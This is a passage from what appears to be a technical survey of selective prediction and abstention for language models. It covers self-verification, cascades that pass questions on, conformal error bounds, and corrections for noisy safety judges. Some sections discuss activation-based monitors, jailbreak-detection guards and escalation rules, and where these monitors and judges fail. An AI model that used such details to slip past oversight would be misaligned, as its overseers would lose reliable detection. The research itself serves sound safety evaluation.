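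Monitors that use a model's activations are becoming more important because the model's text is becoming less informative. Anthropic's interpretability team reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A second stage that reads only text could miss what the model leaves out. Lindsey writes that this improvement makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations.

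### Asking the same model to check itself

A cascade would be simpler if the model that wrote the answer could also serve as the second stage. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) tested this with five open models of 1.1 to 8 billion parameters. Each model chose the option with the highest average log probability per token, then judged its own answer. Phalod measured the model's confidence with the true-or-false method described earlier.

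The comparison included two scores that need no second pass, one based on the average log probability per token and the other on the total over all tokens. The table gives the results for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the model that gained most. ARC-Challenge contains difficult school science questions, and TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions. The error rate is the selective risk when the model answers only the half of the questions it is most confident about.

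| Confidence score | ARC AUROC | ARC error | TruthfulQA AUROC | TruthfulQA error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average log probability | 0.555 | 36.2% | 0.593 | 39.2% |
| Self-verification | 0.886 | 12.1% | 0.667 | 35.1% |
| Total log probability | 0.753 | 14.8% | 0.742 | 25.7% |

On ARC-Challenge, self-verification lowers the error rate by only 2.7 percentage points compared with the total log probability, and on TruthfulQA it does clearly worse. Its gain over the average log probability on ARC-Challenge is larger, but that score is barely better than chance. The comparison with the total log probability isn't exact because that score is also used to select answers, which can differ from the ones the model checked. But an operator has to choose between whole systems, and the one-pass system was often better. At 80 percent coverage, that system had the lower error rate on ARC-Challenge, 23.5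 percent against 27.1.

The smaller models were less stable on TruthfulQA. Rewording the verification prompt changed the AUROC of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model from 0.548 to 0.620. TinyLlama's AUROC was 0.363, so it tended to be more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. A likely reason is that a model that has learned a misconception uses it both to answer and to check the answer. Phalod offers a similar explanation but notes that the two datasets differ in other ways.

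The results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B deserve little weight. The model answered only 27.8 percent of ARC questions correctly, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options, which suggests that the test format didn't suit a reasoning model. All five models are also far behind current ones, and none had to write a free-form answer, so the results don't show how well a leading model can check its own work.

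### Training models to pass questions on

A model can also act as the first stage by declining questions it would probably get wrong, so that another model can try. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, began by testing whether a prompt could make models do this. They told 11 leading models that a wrong answer would lose up to 100 points. The models typically abstained on less than 1 percent of questions and got more than 10 percent wrong.

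The researchers then trained small models with a method they call Reinforced Hesitation, which uses the scoring rule described earlier. A wrong answer loses λ points, so a model with an accurate estimate of its chance of being right should answer only if that estimate is above λ/(1 + λ). The researchers trained a separate model for each penalty and arranged the models in a cascade. The model trained with the highest penalty gets each question first. If it abstains, the question goes to the model with the next lower penalty, and so on.

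The table shows results for Qwen3.5-4B on difficult problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. The last column uses the earlier losses, 100 for a wrong answer and 5 for an abstention, and does not include computation.

| System | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Average queries | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 alone | 88.6% | about 0% | 11.4% | 1 | 11.4 |
| λ = 1 alone | 87.6% | about 6% | 6.25% | 1 | 6.6 |
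| λ = 10 alone | about 63% | 34.4% | 2.75% | 1 | 4.5 |
| Cascade 10, 5, 2, 1 | 88.5% | 4.6% | 6.9% | 1.53 | 7.1 |
| Cascade 10, 5, 2, 1, 0 | 90.0% | about 0.1% | 10.0% | 1.58 | 10.0 |

The training works, since a higher penalty led to fewer wrong answers. The cascades add much less. The full cascade solves slightly more problems than the model with no penalty, and almost matches a majority vote over 16 samples (91.05 percent) with about a tenth of the queries. But its last model almost never abstains, so the cascade makes most of the errors that the cautious models avoided. The four-model cascade barely differs from the λ = 1 model alone, with 0.9 points more correct answers and 0.6 points more wrong ones.

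With these losses, always abstaining would give a loss of 5, and only the λ = 10 model does better. Passing the cases it abstains on to models that abstain less often makes the result worse. A cascade is useful when a wrong answer is only mildly worse than no answer, or when the next stage is more capable. Here all the stages came from the same base model.

Mohamadi and colleagues also tried asking the same model again whenever it abstained. On logic puzzles, allowing up to 64 attempts raised the λ = 1 model's share of correct answers from 77.5 to 92.5 percent and reduced abstentions from 19.5 to 0.5 percent, but wrong answers rose from about 3 to 7 percent. About a fifth of the answers gained by asking again were wrong, compared with about 4 percent of first-attempt answers. Asking until the model answers therefore discards much of the information about risk that an abstention carries.

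An operator also has to choose the penalty before training. Abstention rates differed by 34 percentage points between models trained separately for penalties of 0 and 10, but by only 8 when a single model was given the penalty in its prompt.

### Escalating on a guard's own score

A system could also use the guard's recent scores to decide when to escalate. If several prompts in a row look somewhat suspicious, it could send all later ones to a stricter review. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested this on recorded streams of attack prompts to Llama 2 7B, using two existing guards, MTK and Prompt Guard 2. Of the 1,729 successful attacks in the streams, MTK alone stopped 682 and Prompt Guard 2 alone stopped 501.

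The software averaged the guard's risk score over the last 10 prompts and escalated after three consecutive averages above a threshold. This escalated no additional prompts with MTK and two with Prompt Guard 2, neither of which was a successful attack. Monitors that compared the model's activations with those from known attack methods stopped another 163 to 263 attacks, raising the average share stopped by 7 to 10 percentage points.

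The test doesn't show that a guard's own score is useless for escalation. The threshold was so strict that the rule raised an alarm on at most 0.15 percent of the validation streams, although the researchers allowed up to 5 percent. One of the activation monitors raised an alarm on 10.3 percent of the validation streams that switched between known attack methods. Qian and colleagues warn that this difference in alarm rates makes the comparison unequal.

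The activation monitors may not have chosen prompts better than chance either. They stopped 5.3 to 7.7 attacks for every 100 additional prompts escalated. If the guards flagged prompts in these streams as often as in streams of known attacks, escalating the remaining prompts at random would stop about 9 per 100 with MTK and 6 with Prompt Guard 2. The test contained only attacks, so it did not measure how many harmless prompts the monitors would escalate.

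## Setting an abstention threshold with a statistical guarantee

Several methods related to conformal calibration set an abstention threshold that bounds the rate of wrong answers. The bound applies across a population of inputs, unlike a certificate for a single prompt. Standard conformal calibration, by contrast, doesn't guarantee a low error rate among the answers a system gives.

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, tested one such method with six open-weight models of 3 to 72 billion parameters on eight datasets. The models had to find names in text, answer factual and multiple-choice questions, or extract data as JSON. Combining these models and datasets with up to six confidence scores and four error targets from 5 to 20 percent gave 716 configurations.

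### Errors among all questions and among answers

Suppose a system receives 100 questions, answers 20 and gets 8 of those wrong. Its joint rate, the chance that it answers a question and is wrong, is 8 percent. Its conditional rate, the chance that an answer it gives is wrong, is 40 percent. The conditional rate is the selective risk defined earlier. An operator who wants to limit the total number of mistakes can use the joint rate, but a person reading an answer needs the conditional rate.

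The joint rate equals the conditional rate times the coverage, so a limit on the conditional rate also limits the joint rate. The reverse isn't true. If a model is wrong 24 percent of the time and the system answers a random 41 percent of questions, it gives wrong answers to fewer than 10 percent of all questions, but 24 percent of the answers it gives are still wrong.

The joint rate is also easier to control. Conformal risk control, which extends conformal calibration to average losses, can count an abstention as a loss of zero. With n calibration questions and a target α, it picks the loosest threshold for which

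(wrong answers released + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 99 calibration questions and a target of 10 percent, the threshold may release at most nine wrong answers. The method relies on the fact that a stricter threshold never releases more wrong answers, but the error rate among released answers can still rise, for example from 1 in 10 to 1 in 9 if the stricter threshold withholds a correct answer.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, say that the 2024 conformal abstention method of Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues bounds the joint rate, and argue that bounding the conditional rate is more useful. Their own bound on the conditional rate isn't fully justified, because it treats the model's accuracy on the calibration questions as its true accuracy. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, its true accuracy could plausibly be 50 or 70 percent.

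Other methods differ in which rate they bound and how firmly:

- Kotte and Salem and colleagues aim to bound the conditional rate for the particular threshold that the operator deploys, with 90 and 95 percent confidence.
- Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, bound the conditional rate on average over the calibration sets that the operator might have drawn, so one particular threshold can be worse.
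- Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, bound it only in the limit of unlimited calibration data.
- Lee, Jung and Park (2025), in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, bound it over a whole stream of questions, with an allowance that shrinks as the stream gets longer.
- Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, bound the joint rate.

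### Scanning the thresholds

Kotte's procedure tests thresholds one at a time, from the strictest to the loosest.

1. Give each calibration example a confidence score between 0 and 1, and a loss between 0 (correct) and 1 (completely wrong). A partly correct list of names gets a loss in between.
2. Take 200 evenly spaced thresholds and keep those at which the system would answer at least 20 calibration examples.
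3. At the strictest threshold, compute the average loss R̂ of the n answered examples and add a margin of error. With Hoeffding's inequality, the upper bound is R̂ + √[ln(2/δ) / 2n], where δ is the accepted chance of a false certificate, here 10 percent.
4. If the upper bound is at or below the target, move to the next looser threshold. Stop at the first failure.
5. Deploy the last threshold that passed. If none passed, there is no certificate.

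The following made-up example has a target of 10 percent.

| Threshold | Answered | Wrong | Error rate | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 200 | 2 | 1.0% | 9.7% | pass |
| 0.8 | 400 | 12 | 3.0% | 9.1% | pass |
| 0.7 | 600 | 36 | 6.0% | 11.0% | fail, stop |
| 0.6 | 800 | 44 | 5.5% | 9.8% | not tested |

The system uses 0.8 because the scan stops at the first failure, even though 0.6 would have passed its own test. The scan can certify an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one it meets passes, and the chance of that is at most 10 percent, however many thresholds there are. If the scan continued past failures, each further unsafe threshold would be another chance to pass by luck.

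The choice of bound greatly affects how much data an operator needs. The table shows how many answered examples are needed to certify a target with 90 percent confidence if none of them is wrong.

| Target | Hoeffding | Bernstein | Betting test | Exact binomial test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 150 | 71 | 49 | 22 |
| 5% | 600 | 141 | 95 | 45 |
| 1% | 14,979 | 701 | 463 | 230 |

The Bernstein bound uses the observed variance of the losses, unlike Hoeffding's. The betting test works like the one described earlier for single prompts. The exact test's figure comes from the chance of 22 correct answers in a row at a 10 percent error rate, which is 0.9²² ≈ 0.098, just under 10 percent. Errors in the calibration data raise the number of examples each method needs. If 5 percent of the answered examples are wrong, Hoeffding's bound needs 600 answered examples to certify a 10 percent target, while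 the exact test passes with 4 errors in 80.

The exact test requires yes-or-no losses. The Hoeffding–Bentkus test also handles partial losses, and when the calibration examples contain no errors, it needs no more of them than the exact test. In Kotte's experiments it certified 94 configurations, against 80 for the betting test. Over five random splits, the error rate on test data exceeded the target in 6 of 479 certified cases, or 1.3 percent, while the method allows 10 percent. Kotte leaves the Hoeffding–Bentkus test out of the main results "to preserve the zero-violation narrative". An operator would usually do better with this test than with the betting test, because it is tighter.

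The minimum of 20 examples in step 2 can also make the scan fail needlessly. With 20 examples, the Hoeffding margin alone is 27 percentage points, so if the strictest threshold has only that many, the scan stops at once and certifies nothing, however accurate the model is. This is unlikely with a score such as self-consistency, the share of ten sampled answers that match the main one, because many examples share the highest score. It is more likely with scores that vary smoothly, such as average token probability. An operator can avoid the problem by starting the scan at the first threshold with enough examples to pass. The guarantee still holds because this choice depends only on the scores.

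### The smallest share a system must decline

If a model's base risk exceeds the target, the system has to decline some inputs, and a short calculation gives the minimum. Let m be the base risk, a the target and c the share of inputs answered. The answered inputs have an average loss of at most a, so they contribute at most ac to the base risk. The declined inputs would have had a loss of at most 1 each, so they contribute at most 1 − c. Therefore

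m ≤ ac + (1 − c), which gives 1 − c ≥ (m − a) / (1 − a)

The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 had a base risk of 0.24 when finding names in news articles from the CoNLL dataset. To reach a 10 percent error rate on the inputs it answers, any system built on this model must decline at least (0.24 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10) = 15.6 percent of inputs. The 3-billion-parameter version had a base risk of 0.42, which raises the minimum to 35.6 percent. Lowering this minimum requires a more accurate model or a looser target, because it doesn't depend on the amount of calibration data or the quality of the score.

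A system reaches the floor only if its answer to every input it declines would have been completely wrong. Partial errors make this harder. If losses are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the target is 0.25, the floor is one third, but even a system whose score ranks inputs perfectly by loss has to decline half of them.

Real scores are much further from the floor. Salem and colleagues set a single threshold for science questions from ARC-Challenge, with a 10 percent target and 95 percent confidence.

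| Model | Base risk | Floor | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 12.6% | 2.9% | 15.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.6% | 8.4% | 30.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 22.3% | 13.7% | 70.6% |

Part of the gap is a safety margin, since error rates among the answers averaged 5.4 to 7.0 percent. The rest arises because many correct answers score lower than wrong ones.

An operator also has to choose the target, which should usually be stricter than the loss from an abstention divided by the loss from an error. Kotte recommends using that ratio itself, which is 5 percent with the losses of 5 and 100 used earlier. But under Chow's rule the ratio is the limit on the risk of a single answer, while the target limits the average risk over all answers. Suppose half of the inputs have a risk of 1 percent and half have a risk of 9 percent. Answering everything meets the 5 percent target, with an average loss of 5, but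 declining the riskier half lowers the average loss to 3.

### What the method could certify

The models in Kotte's tests were badly overconfident. The table shows averages over the five smaller models, with the floor for a 10 percent target.

| Dataset | Average confidence | Base risk | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSON extraction | 96.7% | 3.3% | 0% |
| Names in news (CoNLL) | 88.1% | 35.6% | 28.4% |
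| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 80.9% | 44.1% | 37.9% |
| Science and mathematics (MMLU) | 82.4% | 51.6% | 46.2% |
| Search questions (NQ-Open) | 80.6% | 80.4% | 78.2% |

Of the 716 configurations, Hoeffding's bound certified 51, the Bernstein bound 72 and the betting test 80. On held-out data, none of the 80 exceeded its target, and over five random splits only 1 of 409 certified configurations did. But 72 of the 80 were for JSON extraction, where most models met the targets by answering everything. The JSON tasks came from templates, which probably made them easier than tasks with real documents. On the other seven datasets, the betting test certified 8 of 628 configurations.

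The method certified more configurations at looser targets, though the guarantees were weak. With an allowed error rate of 40 percent, the best bound certified 28 percent of the configurations for finding names, 13 percent for factual questions and 19 percent for multiple-choice questions. Hoeffding's bound did better than the Bernstein bound at targets of 25 percent and above, because the Bernstein margin includes a fixed term that outweighs its advantage when losses vary a lot.

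Kotte attributes the lack of certificates outside JSON to the abstention floor. The floor limits how many inputs a system can answer, but it doesn't prevent a certificate for the inputs it does answer. For the largest model on CoNLL, the floor allows a system to answer up to 84 percent of inputs. Kotte tested this model with only two scores, both based on token probabilities. Their AUROCs on CoNLL, averaged over the models, were about 0.54. With scores this close to chance, no threshold could have selected a group of answers with a low error rate.

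The comparison with uncertified thresholds is also uneven, because the certified method's reported results cover only the configurations it managed to certify, which were mostly JSON. In those configurations it had no violations and declined 7.5 percent of inputs. Thresholds tuned by hand on the calibration data exceeded a 10 percent target in 7.5 to 12.5 percent of settings and declined about 85 percent of inputs.

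### Confident wrong answers

Semantic entropy, a popular type of score, samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning and measures how evenly they are spread over the groups. It cannot distinguish a model that gives the same wrong answer every time from one that is always right, because both have an entropy of zero.

Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) found many answers with zero entropy when they tested Qwen3-4B on TriviaQA in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*. An entropy threshold can't separate these answers from one another, which limits how low the error rate can go. If 400 of 1,000 questions have zero entropy and the model gets 60 of those wrong, even the strictest threshold that allows any answers gives an error rate of 15 percent. The system can then meet a 10 percent target only by declining every question. With Ministral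 8B on biomedical questions, no entropy-based score brought the error rate to 15 percent or less while letting the model answer a useful share of the questions.

Phillips and colleagues added a probe that predicts from the prompt's activations whether the model will answer correctly, and used logistic regression to combine its score with an entropy score. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy was the better score for Llama 3.2 3B (AUROC 0.884 against 0.813), while the probe was better for Qwen3-4B (0.888 against 0.844). The combination usually ranked answers better than entropy alone and kept the error rate closer to the target. The main exception was the combination of the probe with semantic entropy on the hardest medical dataset. The tests covered only short answers from models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

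Phillips and colleagues chose the loosest threshold whose observed error rate met the target, without a margin of error. With the entropy scores and strict targets, the error rate on new questions was well above the target. A confidence bound would usually have prevented this by certifying no threshold, but it can't make a weak score useful. Combining similar scores doesn't help much either. When Kotte combined scores based on token probabilities and agreement between samples, the average AUROC rose by 0.004, and the method didn't certify anything that it hadn't already certified with a single score.

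### When the inputs change

Kotte tested the method under distribution shift by calibrating the threshold on news articles and applying it to social media posts or Wikipedia, and by calibrating on trivia questions and applying it to search questions. The error rate among the answers exceeded the 10 percent target in 14 of 16 transfers, and in the other two the system abstained on nearly every input.

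This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the failures may come from thresholds that were never certified. In the main experiments, the method certified no configuration for names or factual questions at a 10 percent target. A system that followed the procedure would have declined every input in those tasks, and Kotte doesn't explain how the transfer tests got thresholds that allowed any answers.

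Kotte also tested adaptive conformal inference, which moves the threshold after each input. The printed update is

new threshold = old threshold + γ × (α − loss)

where γ is the step size and an abstention has a loss of zero. The system answers when its score is at or above the threshold. With α = 0.10 and γ = 0.01, a completely wrong answer lowers the threshold by 0.009, which lets more answers through. A correct answer or an abstention raises it by 0.001. The sign is the wrong way round. The pseudocode contains the same formula and the text describes it the same way, so this isn't a single misprint.

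The results suggest that the code had the same sign error as the printed rule. In the shift from news to social media, the smallest Qwen model had an error rate of 53 percent, but the adaptive system declined only 1 percent of inputs. With the correct sign, an error rate that high would have moved the threshold from the bottom of the scale to the top in about 230 steps, well within the dataset's 1,287 examples. The largest Qwen model declined everything, which is consistent with the printed rule because each abstention raises the threshold further.

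Kotte reports that adaptive thresholds also failed in 14 of 16 transfers at all seven step sizes, and concludes that adaptation can't overcome the abstention floor. But the floor was 33 to 83 percent in these transfers, so a system with a good enough score could still have answered some inputs. The experiment is not evidence against a rule that moves the threshold in the right direction. Even such a rule would control only the joint rate. If it held the joint rate at 10 percent while answering 20 percent of inputs, half of the answers would be wrong.

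A third system in the same study met the target in all 16 transfers, but only because it answered nothing. It did better when the target was easier to reach. On JSON extraction with a 10 percent target, it answered 65 percent of inputs and made no errors. The system requires a correctness label for every answer, including those it withheld, which usually means paying people to do the labeling.

### Learning from users' feedback

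Most deployed systems get feedback only on answers that users see and react to. Lee and colleagues designed ExAUL for this case. It keeps a weight for each of 1,000 possible thresholds.

1. Draw a threshold at random, with better-performing thresholds more likely.
2. Answer if the confidence score is at or above it, and otherwise say "I don't know".
3. If the system answered, record whether the user marked the answer as right or wrong.
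4. Work out the loss for every threshold that would have led to the same decision, and lower the weights of those that did badly.

Step 4 makes the method learn faster. If the system releases an answer with a score of 0.8, the user's reaction also shows what would have happened at every threshold up to 0.8. If the system declines to answer, it would also have declined at every threshold above the answer's score.

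The method makes no assumption about how the questions change, but its guarantee is loose. If the system answers 80 percent of 30,000 questions, the printed bound guarantees, with 90 percent confidence, only that the error rate is at most about 9 percentage points above the target. The error rate came closer to the target in simulated conversations with GPT-5.4. The target was 10 percent, and the error rate fell to about 11 percent after 15,000 questions, compared with 19 percent without abstention.

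The guarantee covers the stream as a whole, so the error rate can still be high on some questions. Lee and colleagues mixed TriviaQA with the harder questions of NQ, again with a 10 percent target. GPT-5.4's overall error rate was 7.0 percent when a steady 20 percent of the questions came from NQ, and 13.8 percent when 80 percent did. Across the mixtures and the two models tested, the error rate stayed at roughly 16 to 21 percent on NQ and 5 to 7 percent on TriviaQA. In these tests, a smaller model gave feedback on every answer, which real users don't do.

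### A separate guarantee for each group

An operator can calibrate a separate threshold for each group of questions to protect people who ask harder ones. Salem and colleagues arrange the groups in a tree, with all questions at the top, subjects below and difficulty levels at the bottom. The system tries the threshold for the most specific group first. If the question doesn't pass, the system moves up the tree, and it declines to answer if the question passes none of the thresholds.

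For all the guarantees to hold at once, the method divides the allowed chance of failure by the number of groups (a Bonferroni correction). With five groups and a 5 percent allowance, each group gets 1 percent. A group with no observed errors then needs 44 answered examples to certify an error rate of at most 10 percent, instead of the 29 needed without the correction.

On ARC-Challenge, the error rate among Qwen3-4B's answers fell from 7.0 percent with a single threshold to 1.8 percent with the tree, and no group's error rate exceeded the 10 percent limit in 500 trials. But the share of questions answered also fell, from 84.9 to 47.8 percent for Qwen3-4B and from 69.5 to 47.5 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen3-4B's error rate was far below the limit, so the method probably declined many questions that the model could have answered.

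These tests also provide little evidence about groups that users would recognize. ARC-Challenge has no subject labels, so Salem and colleagues sorted its questions into easy, medium and hard by the model's own confidence, the same score that the thresholds use. On MMLU-Pro, which has subject labels, one model declined every question and the other, Llama, still had some groups over the limit.

### Searching for the loosest threshold

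The single threshold that Salem and colleagues used for comparison exceeded its limit in 9 to 11 percent of trials, although the method allows only 5 percent. They attribute this to the small calibration set, but the confidence bound already accounts for the set's size. Another likely cause is that the procedure tries 100 thresholds and takes the loosest one that passes, without stopping at the first failure. Random variation in the test set may also have contributed.

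Wang and colleagues study this problem for an earlier method that keeps a running total as the threshold loosens. For a target error rate α, each correct answer lowers the total by α, and each wrong answer raises it by 1 − α. The error rate is within the target when the total is zero or less. Because the total goes up and down, the loosest threshold that qualifies may do so only because of a lucky run of correct answers. They constructed a case in which choosing that threshold exceeds the target error rate, even when the data are independent and come from a fixed source.

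Their correction starts from a threshold that separate data have shown to be safe, and limits how many more questions the search can accept beyond it. The limit shrinks with the reserve, which is the share of questions answered at the safe threshold multiplied by the gap between the target error rate and the error rate at that threshold. Suppose the target is 10 percent, and the safe threshold answers half of the questions with an error rate of 4 percent. The reserve is then 0.5 × (0.10 − 0.04) = 0.03. With 1,000 calibration examples, their more permissive rule allows the search to accept at most 33 more of them, because even if all 33 were wrong, the error rate would stay within the target (53 errors in 533 answers). Coverage can therefore rise only from about 50 to 53 percent.

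Lin and Dong use a simpler correction, which accepts a threshold only if every stricter threshold also qualifies. With a target error rate of 15 percent, their method answered 46.2 percent of conversational questions with an average error rate of 14.3 percent, and 58.7 percent of medical questions with an average error rate of 13.8 percent. It answered 6.1 and 7.4 percentage points more of the questions, respectively, than Hoeffding's bound allowed. But averages this close to the target suggest that the error rate exceeded 15 percent at some individual thresholds, and the method gives no bound for a calibration set of limited size.

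### Choosing among several answers

All of these methods accept or reject a single answer, even if the model could have written a better one. Emmenegger and colleagues instead change which answers the model is likely to give.

1. Sample 20 answers to each calibration prompt. Have another model rate its confidence in each claim, and multiply the ratings to get a score for the whole answer.
2. Label each answer as right or wrong.
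3. For each possible threshold, remove the answers that score below it. Give the original 20 answers a total weight of 0.9 and an abstention a weight of 0.1, and compute the chance that a random draw from what remains is wrong.
4. Choose the loosest threshold that keeps the average of this chance within the target, after corrections for sample size and for cases where a stricter threshold would do worse.
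5. For a new prompt, sample 20 answers, apply the threshold and draw from what remains, including the abstention.

Suppose 4 of the 20 answers pass, and one of them is wrong. Each has a weight of 0.045 and abstention has a weight of 0.10, so the total is 0.28. The system abstains with probability 0.10/0.28 = 36 percent and gives the wrong answer with probability 0.045/0.28 = 16 percent. If no answers pass, it always abstains. The guarantee limits the joint rate of answering and being wrong, which is 16 percent here. Of the answers the system gives to this prompt, 25 percent are wrong.

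In tests with Llama 3.3 70B on short biographies and mathematics problems, the new method and an earlier one that deletes low-confidence claims from a finished answer both met their targets. In mathematics, deleting steps often left an incomplete solution once the target required at least 60 percent of outputs to be free of errors. The answers that the new method gave became more likely to be complete as the target got stricter.

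The results for biographies were mixed. The new method's answers were still more helpful than the older method's shortened ones, but a judge model rated a shortened biography above an abstention, so the older method scored higher overall. The new method's answers were also slightly less likely to be entirely correct. If a model lacks information about a person, all 20 of its biographies may contain errors, and the system can avoid an error only by abstaining. Sampling and rating 20 answers also takes far more computation than checking one.

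## When the test for a violation is itself wrong

Every risk estimate so far depends on a checker that decided which answers counted as violations. If the checker makes mistakes, a well-calibrated estimate predicts the checker's verdicts rather than actual violations. In Kruthof's test of research proposals, switching the checker to another judge model raised GPT-5.4's measured failure rate more than fivefold.

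### What a faulty checker reports

A checker can miss a violation, and it can flag a good answer. The rate it reports is

observed rate = true rate × detection rate + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate

Huang and colleagues trained a judge model called CalibEval to label the sampled endings that the output monitor ProbGuard learns from. On 1,000 answers from the PKU dataset, CalibEval flagged 94.4 percent of those that the dataset's annotations mark as unsafe and 5.8 percent of those they mark as safe. A true risk of 1 percent then appears as

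0.01 × 0.944 + 0.99 × 0.058 ≈ 6.7 percent

Most of this comes from false alarms, because there are 99 good answers for every bad one. The table applies the formula to CalibEval and to GPT-5, which had a detection rate of 99.6 percent and a false-alarm rate of 41.4 percent on the same answers.

| True risk | Reported by CalibEval | Reported by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.8% | 41.4% |
| 1% | 6.7% | 42.0% |
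| 20% | 23.5% | 53.0% |
| 50% | 50.1% | 70.5% |
| 90% | 85.5% | 93.8% |

A system that learned its estimates from CalibEval's labels would estimate a 5.8 percent risk even for a prompt that never led to a violation. With the costs used earlier, it would never release an answer unchecked.

The annotations may also be wrong. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 3 Pro flagged 49.0 and 39.2 percent of the answers that annotators marked safe, about as many as GPT-5 did. Since models from three companies disagree with the annotations in the same direction, the annotators may have used a narrower definition of "unsafe" than the models did, and CalibEval may have learned it.

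### Correcting the rate

If the checker's error rates are known, the formula can be turned around:

true rate = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this correction to Rogan and Gladen's 1978 work on estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect screening test. For CalibEval, the correction changes an observed rate of 6.7 percent to (0.067 − 0.058)/0.886, or about 1 percent.

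The correction is imprecise for small risks. CalibEval's accuracy figures imply that 500 of the 1,000 test answers were safe, so its false-alarm rate has a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. That alone gives the corrected risk a margin of about 2.3 points, which is too wide to distinguish 1 percent from zero or from 3 percent. Reducing it to half a point would take about 10,700 hand-labelled safe answers. Labelling about 1,500 randomly chosen answers by hand would give the same precision without using the judge.

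Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, worked out when a corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than the same number of human labels used directly. By their formula, a judge that is right 94.3 percent of the time on both good and bad answers does so only if the true rate is between about 7 and 93 percent, which excludes rare violations. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, gave a more precise estimate than human labels.

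An operator who only needs to know whether a failure rate is below a limit can adjust the limit instead of correcting the rate. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) apply the first formula to the limit and subtract a margin for uncertainty about the judge. With CalibEval as the judge, a limit of 1 percent and 10,000 judged answers, a model would pass only if less than about 4.9 percent of its answers were flagged. But CalibEval would flag about 5.8 percent of the answers from a model that never broke the rule, so that model would almost certainly fail.

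### Error rates that change with the input

The correction still works if violations become more or less common, but it assumes that the checker's two error rates stay the same. Suppose CalibEval's false-alarm rate is only 3 percent on a new kind of prompt. A true risk of 1 percent then appears as 3.9 percent, and the correction changes that estimate to −2.1 percent.

This happens with the published figures for GPT-5. Huang and colleagues also used GPT-5 to judge jailbreak attempts, and it flagged 24 answers as unsafe in one set of 100 undefended attempts. A false-alarm rate of 41.4 percent would have produced at least about 41 flags, and correcting for it gives an unsafe-answer rate of −30 percent. GPT-5 must therefore raise fewer false alarms on these answers, probably because many are plain refusals.

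Audits of safety judges have found such differences in several settings. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) reports that changing the style of the answers raised one judge's miss rate by up to 24 percentage points on the same dataset. The judges tested in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) were better at recognizing violent content than unsafe financial advice. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) reports that 13 judges seldom changed their verdicts when given a definition of safety that differed from their own. An operator with an unusual rule therefore can't rely on error rates measured for a common rule.

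*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four safety judges with human labels on 6,642 answers to harmful requests. The judges' accuracy varied with the attack, the model and the topic, and on average was only slightly better than chance. But people labelled only answers that another automatic judge had flagged, and they found 22 percent of these harmful. The test therefore leaves out most of the easy refusals, so the judges would be more accurate on the full set of answers.

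False alarms matter even more when an attack makes many attempts. One attack in the study tries up to 10,000 variations of a request and counts as successful if the judge flags at least one answer. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, and its mistakes are independent, an attack that makes all 10,000 attempts will appear to succeed about 63 percent of the time even if every answer is harmless.

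Some researchers argue that a judge is safe to use if its errors are mostly false alarms. In *SARSteer* (2025), the judge wrongly flagged 43 of 314 safe outputs and missed only 3 of 186 unsafe ones, and the paper treats its reported attack rates as upper limits. The limits hold for outputs like those in the sample, but the judge could miss a larger share of harmful answers written in a new style.

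Correcting for a judge's errors can make a comparison between models less accurate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models on biology questions, where Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, scored Gemma 12.7 points lower than Qwen. A correction that used the same error rates for both models increased Gemma's apparent deficit to 33.0 points, with a 95 percent interval of 19.4 to 49.3. The judge could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, and the judge's error rates for Qwen were very different. A method that used separate human labels for each model correctly placed Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8.

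### A certificate for database queries

*Certified Against Which Oracle?* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) measures how the checker affects a text-to-SQL system that declines uncertain questions. "Oracle" is their word for the checker.

1. A model writes 50 queries for each question.
2. The software runs the queries and groups those that return the same result.
3. The system takes its answer from the largest group, and its confidence is that group's share of the usable queries.
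4. Conformal risk control uses half of the questions to set a confidence threshold, with a target of 10 percent for the joint rate of answering and being wrong.
5. The other half of the questions shows how often the system answers wrongly at that threshold.

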